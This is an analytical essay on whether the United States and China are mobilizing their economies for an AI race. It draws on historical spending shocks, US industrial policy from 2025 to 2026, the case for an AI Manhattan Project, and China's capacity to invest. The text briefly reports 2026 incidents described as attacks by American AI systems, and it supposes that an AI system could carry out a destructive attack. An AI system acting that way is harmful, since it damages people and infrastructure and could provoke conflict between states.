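| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Attack | Japan | About 2,400 dead | Yes | From 11 to 42 percent in two years |
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | Demonstration | Soviet Union | None | Yes | A plan, but little money |
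| Invasion of South Korea, 1950 | Attack on another country | North Korea and its Soviet backers | None at first | Yes | From 5 to 14 percent in three years |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Demonstration | Soviet Union | None | Yes | NASA at 0.2 percent by 1961 |
| Oil embargo, 1973 | Hostile act without fighting | Arab oil exporters | Fuel shortages | Partly | Energy research peaked at 0.1 percent |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Demonstration | A Chinese company | Share prices, which recovered | Unclear | Almost none |
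| AI incidents, 2026 | Attacks by American AI systems | None | Few with a proven link to AI | For security, but cheaply | Proposals in the hundreds of millions of dollars |

An armed attack by a hostile state is the best predictor of a large spending increase. One preceded all three of the large increases, although the attacks in 1940 and 1950 were on other countries. Visible losses are a much weaker predictor. Americans queued for petrol in 1973 but still spent little on energy research, and they began to rearm in 1940 before they had lost anything themselves. A named enemy and a remedy that money can buy may both be necessary, but they are not sufficient. Both were present after the Soviet atomic test, and Truman still went on planning a small defence budget.

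Given these features, we would expect the economy to mobilize in 1941 but not in 1957. They do not explain why Sputnik led to a government programme and DeepSeek to almost nothing, since both were demonstrations by a rival. One difference is that Sputnik called for bigger rockets, which only the government would buy, while R1 suggested that clever engineering could replace some of the spending. The other is that companies were already paying for data centres, so a president who wanted more of them did not need to ask Congress for the money. After the DeepSeek crash, the four hyperscalers planned to spend about $320 billion in 2025, or roughly 1 percent of American GDP, which is more than NASA's share at its peak.

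With only eight cases and four features, almost any pattern can be made to fit. The table also leaves out differences between leaders. Eisenhower turned down most of what his advisers wanted after Sputnik, and Kennedy decided to go to the Moon three and a half years after the launch. The comparison is more useful for ruling out explanations than for predicting how much spending a future shock would prompt.

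### Fear of AI against fear of a rival

Fear of AI may have begun to slow the race in 2026. Companies that had competed for years stopped training models and asked for laws that would bind them all. After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except for the American term for the technology, "super intelligence". When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave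 no details.

In Richardson's arms-race model, a little shared caution can reduce spending a lot. Fear of AI would act like cost, which the model represents by the drag terms a and b, because each side would become more reluctant to spend as its own systems grew more powerful. With reactions of 0.8 and everything else at 1, each side's spending settled at 5. If both drags rise by 20 percent, to 1.2, spending settles at half that level, 1/(1.2 − 0.8) = 2.5. If only one side becomes more cautious, its spending settles at about 3.2 and its rival's at about 3.6, because the rival has less to react to. But in the model, a rival always spends less when the other side cuts back. A real rival that is behind might treat the pause as a chance to catch up.

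The other reading is that each side's fear of the other will outlast the pauses. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures. After the meeting, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called keeping the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the modest results of the September summit might be about as much as the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up.

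The spending figures support this second, gloomier reading. The four hyperscalers' capex was 84 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, even though the Hugging Face attack and the calls for a slower pace both came in that quarter. A company that pauses training can keep its chip orders and use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on 19 November, 11 days before it announced its delay. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company is still racing to build superintelligence because it believes it can set an example of safety only from near the front.

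Caution has so far changed how companies train their models more than how much they build. A binding law from Congress could change that. In his November essay, Amodei said only legislation could make every company comply, and proposed letting a regulator block the release of models that were too dangerous. A company that might not be allowed to sell its next model would have less reason to build a data centre for it.

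AI incidents could also increase spending. If an AI system carried out a destructive attack and officials blamed China, the country would face both a hostile state and visible losses, and more computing power for defence would look like an obvious remedy. The situation would resemble the start of the Korean War in 1950 more than the launch of Sputnik in 1957. Officials might also blame the wrong country, since they struggled to explain failures in their own systems after the November outages. The incident channel could reduce this danger if the two governments used it before assigning blame. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to disclose.

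## United States government action on AI, 2025–2026

The Trump administration has treated AI as a race with China since its first week, but it has left companies to pay for almost all of it. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion. None of the money was federal, but Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity.

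The government became more involved in a later project, a 10-gigawatt site that SoftBank is developing in southern Ohio. Mint's *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $250 billion financing* reports that the US government controls the site's power and that Japan is paying for it under a trade deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide who would get the electricity. This was much like how officials allocated scarce materials during the Second World War, but it involved only one site.

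### Permits, land and tax relief

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which made more than 90 policy recommendations, many of them for agencies to remove obstacles. The same day, Trump signed an order to speed up permits for large data centres and open federal land to them. The Energy Department then offered four of its sites, including the old Manhattan Project site at Oak Ridge. The order also required the Commerce Department to arrange loans, loan guarantees, grants or tax incentives, but only Congress could provide new money for them.

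Faster permits can be worth a lot to companies and cost taxpayers little. If investors want a 10 percent return, a $10 billion data centre that sits idle for a year waiting for a power line costs them about $1 billion in lost returns.

Congress probably helped AI investment most through a tax rule that does not mention AI. Since July 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in its first year instead of over about six tax years. At a 21 percent tax rate and a 10 percent return, deducting earlier is worth about $3 on every $100 of servers. If companies installed $350 billion of servers in the United States in a year, they would gain roughly $10 billion.

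### Intel and Nvidia

In August 2025 the government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. The purchase needed no new appropriation because Congress had already provided the money for chip manufacturing. According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, the company received $5.7 billion at closing and could earn up to $3.2 billion more by making chips for the government under a separate programme.

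Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, two weeks before the company signed a deal giving the government shares. A shareholder lawsuit cites Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned that refusing the deal could have consequences he couldn't predict. *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a Los Angeles Times commentary on the court papers, describes a threat delivered on Trump's behalf and says the government got its shares for nothing. The Biden administration had, however, already awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion in grants.

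The government gained little control over what Intel makes. The earlier grants had depended on Intel finishing factories and meeting production targets, but the new deal dropped those conditions for the money the government paid early. The Commerce Department must also generally vote its shares as Intel's board recommends.

Intel was the largest of many such deals. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 federal deals for shares, or for rights to buy them, worth about $30 billion in total. They cover mining, quantum computing and energy as well as chips. The Intel stake was worth $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion by October 2026.

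The administration intervened at Nvidia without owning any shares. Chief executive Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his private life raised security concerns. The board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed it to. Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* relays a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage. This 1950 law, passed during the Korean War, lets the president direct factories towards defence needs. Officials reportedly considered using it to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026) notes a later report that Trump raised the idea of investing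 in Nvidia.

An expert cited in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) calls this approach "chaotic state capitalism". In both cases the government overrode normal procedure within days, which suggests urgency, but it spent very little to do so.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest the government has come to a crash programme for AI. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI and federal supercomputers, and the administration compared it to the Manhattan Project. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) placed it in a tradition of "national mobilizations". More than 15 agencies had together committed over $5 billion, but their contributions included datasets and research facilities, so some of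 the total may not have been new money.

Congress has been much less willing to fund AI than the administration's announcements would suggest. The administration asked for $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2027 for an Energy Department office that would build AI supercomputers, but both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would cap spending on Genesis work at about $468 million, less than 1 percent of the $54.2 billion it would give the whole department, a total reported in Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. The cap is about 0.0014 percent of GDP, less than a hundredth of NASA's share before the decision to go to the Moon.

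The mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding". Industry partners have promised another $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing time and access to their models. By October 2026 the programme had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The projects are too new to judge by their scientific results.

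The administration has also tried to cut other research. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reports that the administration's 2027 budget again proposes cutting the National Science Foundation by more than half, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. The cut would nearly equal the total that federal agencies have committed to Genesis. A government mobilizing science for a race would be unlikely to propose this cut unless it thought the foundation's work had little to do with winning.

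### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's main response to the AI incidents of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The committee has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the government should do about them. At its first meeting it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study the risks, according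 to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

Trump's announcement of the Super Intelligence Force gave it no budget. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force will consider how to improve the government's response to AI incidents using powers that agencies already have. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have to report security breaches, and quotes Democrats who object that the force has no backing from Congress. The closest precedent may be the review that produced NSC-68, which also led to little spending until the Korean War began.

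### The federal share

| Initiative | Announced | Federal commitment | Federal money paid or awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | $500 billion over four years | None | None |
| Action Plan and permitting order | No total | No new appropriation | None identified |
| Intel stake | $8.9 billion | $8.9 billion, from existing chip funds | About $6.2 billion paid |
| Genesis Mission | Over $7.5 billion, including industry's $2.5 billion | Over $5 billion | Energy Department awards of roughly $0.8 billion |
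| White House accord | No sum | None | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | No sum | None | None |

The Intel payment is an estimate. Intel hands over shares from a reserve as it earns the second part of the money, and the number it had handed over by September 2026 implies about $0.5 billion on top of the $5.7 billion. The Genesis figure is the sum of awards and funding calls reported in FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* and Graham's (2026) *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. Some of them may overlap, and the department may not have paid the money yet.

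Federal commitments in the table come to about $14 billion, or about 1 percent of the roughly $1.16 trillion in hyperscaler capex for 2025 and 2026. Counting all 43 equity deals, many of which have little to do with AI, would raise the share to about 3 percent. Neither figure includes tax relief, loans to power companies, or the armed forces' purchases of AI software and drones.

### Five tests of mobilization

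A government can help an industry without mobilizing for it. In earlier mobilizations, governments provided large sums of money, directed production, gave their own projects priority over civilian users, imposed new taxes or sold bonds, and controlled prices or labour.

| Test | Historical example | Record on AI by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large appropriations | NASA at 0.8 percent of GDP | Failed: Congress rejected even $1.2 billion |
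| Directed production | The end of civilian car-making in 1942 | Failed: officials reportedly discussed it for Nvidia |
| Priority over civilian users | Steel and copper allocations; Apollo's priority rating | Met in small part: faster permits, federal land, the Ohio power |
| New taxes or bonds | Income tax and war bonds | Failed: companies received tax relief |
| Controls on prices or labour | The American price freeze and British direction of labour | Failed |

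Apollo would have passed only the first and third tests, so a project can be urgent without passing all five. But a country could hardly spend 40 percent of GDP on a project without passing most of them, because the resources would have to come largely from households. The record on AI looks more like the start of an industrial policy under an unusually forceful president than the start of a mobilization.

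### Would the government guarantee AI debt?

The government could support far more spending by guaranteeing loans than by paying for data centres itself. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could help the company finance its chips. She withdrew the suggestion within hours, saying OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five leading AI companies, and that if one failed, others would replace it.

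OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not want guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for chip factories. About a week before Friar spoke, OpenAI had also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers.

Loan guarantees are tempting because the budget records only the loss that officials expect. If Congress guaranteed $1 trillion of AI loans, or about 3 percent of GDP, and officials expected to lose 10 percent, it would have to appropriate $100 billion. If half of the loans failed and lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar, taxpayers would lose $300 billion. Guarantees also don't free workers or electricity for AI.

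So far, suppliers have provided the largest guarantees. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia considered backing about $250 billion of OpenAI's commitments in Ohio but reduced its initial offer to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). The administration has announced no general guarantee for AI data centres, but it has given some indirect help, such as a $1 billion loan in November 2025 towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy.

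The argument returned in November 2026 as lenders grew more nervous. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, the conservative columnist Horowitz cites a Reuters report that insuring the debt of the cloud company CoreWeave cost about 13 percent of the debt's value a year. He fears a bailout in 2027. He thinks a government that helps choose Nvidia's chief executive and considers buying Nvidia's shares will find it harder to let investors take their losses.

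Sacks's argument holds if one company fails, but is much weaker if many fail together. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023, in which AI companies and their suppliers took on about $650 billion of debt and $300 billion of equity investment linked to one another's future sales. If demand fell, several could run short of money at the same time. A government that considers AI vital to national security might then rescue them despite its earlier promises, although the new Democratic Congress would probably demand a role in the decision.

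### The case for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at almost all mental work. The commission proposed long-term contracts for AI and cloud companies and the highest priority rating for their supplies.

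Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted such a project five months earlier. He expected the government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress for chips and power. He reasoned that superintelligence would determine the outcome of military competition, that private laboratories could not keep its secrets from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave such a weapon to a start-up. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily and keep working as contractors.

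Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated how much computing power such a project could gather. They assumed that the government would start the project, that private companies' chips would be combined, and that yearly spending would reach the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA at its peak. Based on 2025 GDP, those shares were $122 billion and $244 billion a year, respectively.

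Their calculation for the larger budget gives the number of arithmetic operations available for training one model:

C = 0.8 × B × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × p × t × 0.4 × 2

B is the yearly budget of $244 billion, and 0.8 is the share spent on hardware. The terms in brackets add up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30 percent more computing power every year. Each dollar initially buys p = 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and t is 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and using less precise numbers doubles that speed. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second method, which extrapolates Nvidia's sales, gives 27 million H100-type chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

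Berg and Ho estimate that the project could train a model using 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend. They estimate that it would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, which new gas plants planned for 2027 could supply if the government gave the project priority under the Defense Production Act. The power estimate looks low because it appears to assume that chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed draw only 40 percent of their full power, when they can draw much more. At full power, the project would need about 18 gigawatts.

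They acknowledge other problems. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project but also cut off its chips. Companies normally test ideas on smaller models before attempting a much larger one, and extra money cannot remove all of the delay this adds. The estimate also leaves out the price increases that such a large buyer would cause.

### Is a state project inevitable?

The strongest reason to doubt that a state project is coming is that private companies already supply more than it would. The four hyperscalers' capital spending, as a share of GDP, is already well above NASA's peak, and Horowitz reports that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, almost as much as a year of the Manhattan-sized budget. Berg and Ho found that an Apollo-sized budget was in line with the existing trend in Nvidia's sales. A state project could still concentrate computing power. Berg and Ho estimate that putting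 the chips under one organisation would give it four or five times as much as the largest private project has. But the chips couldn't serve paying customers while they were all training one model, so the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

History also gives reason for doubt. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but the American government mostly buys these from private companies and keeps only the last steps secret, such as the design of a bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their production. If AI turns out to be a general input like electricity, officials could protect its military uses without taking over the data centres.

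The analogy is weaker if the model itself is the weapon. A rival that stole a power station's blueprints would still have to build the station, but one that stole a finished model could run it on chips it already had. The government would have good reason to control the companies' security and perhaps their researchers, and it might act suddenly if it realised the danger late. The period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast has at least another year left, and the intervention at Nvidia makes a takeover easier to imagine than when he wrote.

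However, a government takeover would not necessarily bring spending closer to a wartime level. If the government bought the same data centres that companies are already buying, private investment would fall by as much as public spending rose, and AI's share of GDP would stay the same. The share would rise only if Congress added money beyond what companies already spend. In 2026, Congress was reluctant to add even $1.2 billion.

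## China's capacity to mobilize for an AI race

China has invested around 40 percent of its GDP every year for more than two decades without fighting a war. The share peaked at 46.6 percent in 2011 and was 40.6 percent in 2024, according to CEIC's *China Investment*. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates it at 38.8 percent for 2025.

A country at peace can evidently set aside a wartime share of its output. But China's investment is spread across flats, motorways, power stations, car plants and many other projects rather than mobilized for one goal. Its capacity to mobilize for an AI race depends on how much of that money the Chinese government could redirect.

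### How China finances so much investment

Chinese households, companies and governments together saved 42.1 percent of GDP in 2025, about two and a half times the American rate. Investment at home used 38.8 points of this, and the other 3.3 went abroad. Households save a lot partly because public pensions and health insurance are limited, and households also receive a fairly small share of national income. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) reports that household consumption was 39 percent of China's GDP in 2023, compared with an average of 59 percent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

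Limits on moving money abroad keep most of these savings in Chinese banks. The state owns the biggest banks and can steer their lending. Local governments also raised money from urban land, because they control the right to use it. A city could compensate farmers for a field, build a road to it, lease it to a developer and spend the profit on more roads. Cities also set up companies, known as local government financing vehicles, to borrow against future land sales. The property slump that began in 2021 has cut off most of this money. By the IMF's figures, finance from land sales fell from 2.4 percent of GDP in 2020 to 0.7 percent in 2025.

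The property slump also left builders and steelworks with idle capacity that they could use for other work. Investment in property development fell from nearly 15 trillion yuan in 2021 to about 8 trillion in 2025.

By a rough calculation, China could devote about 30 percent of GDP to AI before households had to consume less, compared with about 18 percent for the United States under the same assumptions. China already spends about 1 percent of GDP on AI. Cutting other investment by 64 percent, as in the American calculation, would free about 24 percent of GDP. Giving up the trade surplus would add 4 percentage points, and using idle capacity would add 1 more, based on the IMF's estimate. Reaching 40 percent would require Chinese households to cut their consumption by about a quarter, and American households by a third.

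The true margin may be smaller, because China's investment figures are doubtful. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* points out that official data showed spending on buildings and equipment falling by 11 percent between July and November 2025, while GDP figures for the third quarter still showed investment adding to growth. Some of China's industrial capacity, such as its cement works, also cannot be used to make chips.

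### Plans, funds and company budgets

China's leaders use the term "whole-nation system" for concentrating the country's laboratories, universities and factories on one task, and they credit it with the atomic bomb of 1964 and the first Chinese satellite in 1970. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, promises an improved version that also gives leading technology companies a role. But Chinese officials have dozens of goals, whereas Apollo's managers had one. In the English text of the plan, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government commits itself to "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The plan's list of frontier research includes AI alongside nuclear fusion, brain science and polar exploration.

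The government's main AI policy, AI Plus, dates from August 2025. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for building any particular system.

The Chinese state supports AI through chip investment, bank finance and computing subsidies. The finance ministry, state banks and other state investors put 344 billion yuan into the third national chip fund in 2024. The state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of finance for AI businesses over five years, though borrowers will have to repay much of that. Cities give companies vouchers that cover part of the bill for renting computing power. Shanghai offered 600 million yuan of these vouchers in 2025.

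In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials were drafting a much larger programme, which would spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. The government had not confirmed the plan, according to *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026). Government bonds would provide most of the money, state telecom companies would run most of the centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology. In July the state planning agency said it expected 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks by 2030, mainly from companies, according to *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (Xinhua, 2026). The two figures probably include some of the same spending.

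| Spending | Who pays | Sum | Yearly rate, % of China's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Company | Up to $70 billion in 2026 (reported) | 0.3 |
| Tencent | Company | 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 | 0.2 |
| Alibaba | Company | 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 | 0.1 |
| Computing networks, 2026–30 | Mainly companies | 4 trillion yuan | 0.5 |
| Data-centre plan (unconfirmed) | Mainly the state | 2 trillion yuan over five years | 0.25 |
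| Third chip fund | State investors | 344 billion yuan over several years | Under 0.1 |

City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* gives the figures for Tencent and Alibaba. Tencent spent more in that quarter than in all of 2025. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was considering more than doubling its 2025 total, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). At these rates the three companies are spending about 0.7 percent of Chinese GDP a year. That is a third of the equivalent American share, and about a fifth as much in dollars. Some of the spending is on data centres abroad or is unrelated to AI.

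China's big technology companies are running short of cash, as their American rivals are. In the third quarter, free cash flow was minus 69 billion yuan at Tencent and minus 34.5 billion at Alibaba, and ByteDance has arranged a loan of $29.6 billion. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive expects spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive after that. China's high savings do not automatically reach its AI companies. Kyle Chan, testifying to a US House committee in April 2026, named limited capital as one of two constraints on Chinese AI laboratories, especially start-ups. The other was American export controls.

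### Power and construction are plentiful, chips are not

China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025, eight to ten times as much as the United States. Most of this was solar and wind, which don't generate power all the time, so growth in electricity use is a better measure of added supply. Chinese consumption rose by about 500 terawatt-hours in 2025, enough to run 57 gigawatts of data centres continuously. Alibaba plans to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Running them all would take about a third of the electricity China added in 2025.

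China could also get more power from its existing coal plants, which have about 1,200 gigawatts of capacity but produce only about half of what they could. Raising their output to 60 percent of capacity would yield another 120 gigawatts, more than five times what all American data centres used in 2024. This would mean burning much more coal, and the grid needs some of those plants in reserve. Even so, China is better placed than the United States, where data centres have already pushed up the price of reserve power in some regions.

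Construction is also quick. ByteDance has held preliminary talks about adding 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap renewable power and a cold climate, and wants to take them over in early 2028. Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım* puts the cost at about 160 billion yuan per gigawatt. The social media company RedNote has budgeted 15 billion yuan for a 600-megawatt centre in the same city, which is 25 billion yuan per gigawatt, excluding chips. If the two estimates are comparable, chips account for about five-sixths of the cost of an AI data centre in China.

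China makes very few of the most advanced AI chips. David Feith, a former American official, testified to Congress in June 2026 and cited estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute expected Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million on the American side. At an assumed price of $50,000 each, the higher figure for Huawei would be worth $8 billion, or less than 0.04 percent of Chinese GDP. The estimate leaves out other Chinese designers, including Alibaba, and the institute has argued for tighter export controls. But chips would still be the main constraint unless China's true total were many times higher.

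More money cannot easily fix China's shortage of advanced chips. The most advanced chip factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell them to China. China still imports high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, according to a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The state can pay factories to make chips on older machines and throw away the many that fail. This would raise AI's share of GDP considerably, but it would buy much less computing power than the same money buys in the United States.

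Washington began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. Chinese companies got around the rules partly by renting chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). DeepSeek used nearly three times as many chips of similar speed to train V3. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if a data centre starts renting them to Chinese customers.

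*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term computing targets and investment plans. The article also cites an estimate that chips rented abroad could have provided about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027.

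| Need | China's position | Could more money relieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Large yearly growth and underused coal plants | Yes, for many times the present demand |
| Construction | Spare capacity since the property slump | Yes, quickly |
| Chip design | Good enough for many uses, but behind Nvidia | Partly, over several years |
| Chipmaking tools and memory | Dependent on imports for the most advanced kinds | Only slowly |
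| Foreign chips | At the mercy of American licences | No |

If China spent on AI at a wartime scale, even electricity would run short. Spending 40 percent of GDP would mean about 58 trillion yuan a year. At 160 billion yuan per gigawatt, that would buy roughly 360 gigawatts of data centres annually. Each year's additions would use nearly a third as much electricity as the whole country does now.

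### The Third Front

China has mobilized in peacetime before. In the spring of 1964 Mao Zedong proposed building a second set of heavy and defence industries in the interior, where an enemy would find them hard to reach. China had fallen out with the Soviet Union, and most of its factories were near the coast or in the north-east. Mao's planners moved slowly until American aircraft bombed North Vietnam in August, then within months shifted money and people to the interior region, which they called the Third Front.

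Between 1964 and 1980 the Chinese state spent about 205 billion yuan on the Third Front, or 39 percent of its construction budget. The share was just over half in the second half of the 1960s, when state construction was about 10 percent of GDP. The Third Front therefore took roughly 5 percent of GDP in those years, in addition to the ordinary military budget. Britain's railway investors spent a slightly larger share of GDP at their peak, but for only three years.

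Much of the money was wasted. Officials began building before engineers had finished their surveys. They scattered workshops along mountain valleys and put some in caves for fear of air raids, so a single factory might have to truck parts between buildings miles apart. The economist Barry Naughton estimated in 1988 that China's industrial output was 10 to 15 percent lower than it would have been without the programme. President Nixon's visit in 1972 reduced the fear of war, and in the 1980s the government closed many of the plants or moved them to cities. Some plants lasted, including the steelworks at Panzhihua, and the railways opened up regions that had been very hard to reach.

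The episode fits the American record, in which an armed attack, even on another country, led to far more spending than a rival's technical success. It also shows that a Chinese leader could redirect half of the state's construction budget to one purpose within about two years. Investment is a much larger share of China's economy today, so half of it would be nearly 20 percent of GDP. But private companies and households now make many of the investment decisions, and China lacks the technology to make the best AI chips, whereas Mao's planners already had the technology to build their factories.

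### Debt, weak demand and duplicate building

China's public debt was 126.6 percent of GDP in 2025 by the IMF's broadest measure, which includes the cities' financing vehicles, and the IMF expects it to pass 150 percent by 2030. By the same measure, Chinese governments were borrowing more than 14 percent of GDP a year. The debt constrains cities much more than it does the central government, which could borrow for ten years at about 1.8 percent. Consumer prices were not rising, so the central government had room to spend without causing inflation. IMF staff were urging it to spend more, though on households and unfinished housing instead of industry.

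Weak consumption is a bigger obstacle for companies. In the third quarter, Alibaba earned about 18 billion yuan from AI products and spent 50.5 billion on capital expenditure. Its AI revenue is growing very fast, but if customers will pay only low prices, a private build-out needs state support or foreign buyers.

AI in China could suffer from "involution", the Chinese term for ruinous competition. This has already happened in solar panels and electric cars, where too many local governments backed factories making the same things. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, and that the central government has encouraged them to build somewhat ahead of demand. Each mayor gains jobs and tax revenue from a local data centre, even if it takes customers from the next city's. The *Annual Consultation Report China 2025* (2026) from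 AMRO, a regional monitoring body, attributes over-investment in a few industries to official incentives.

China's leaders know that provinces are duplicating each other's AI projects. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A reported 2-trillion-yuan plan would link scattered data centres into one network by 2028, which suggests that planners want to make more use of what cities have already built. Effective state planning might therefore lower AI spending as a share of GDP by stopping duplicate projects.

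### Is Beijing racing?

Chinese companies are plainly racing. Tencent's record spending, announced in November 2026, leaves little doubt of that. Analysts disagree about the government.

Späth rejected the idea of an AI race in the title of his July 2026 paper, *The Great AI Game: The Race That Isn't One*. A month earlier, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy had said in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that AI infrastructure would shape the global balance of power and that democracies had only a narrow window to pull ahead. They called the worldwide build-out "one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history", a description that fits American companies better than the Chinese state.

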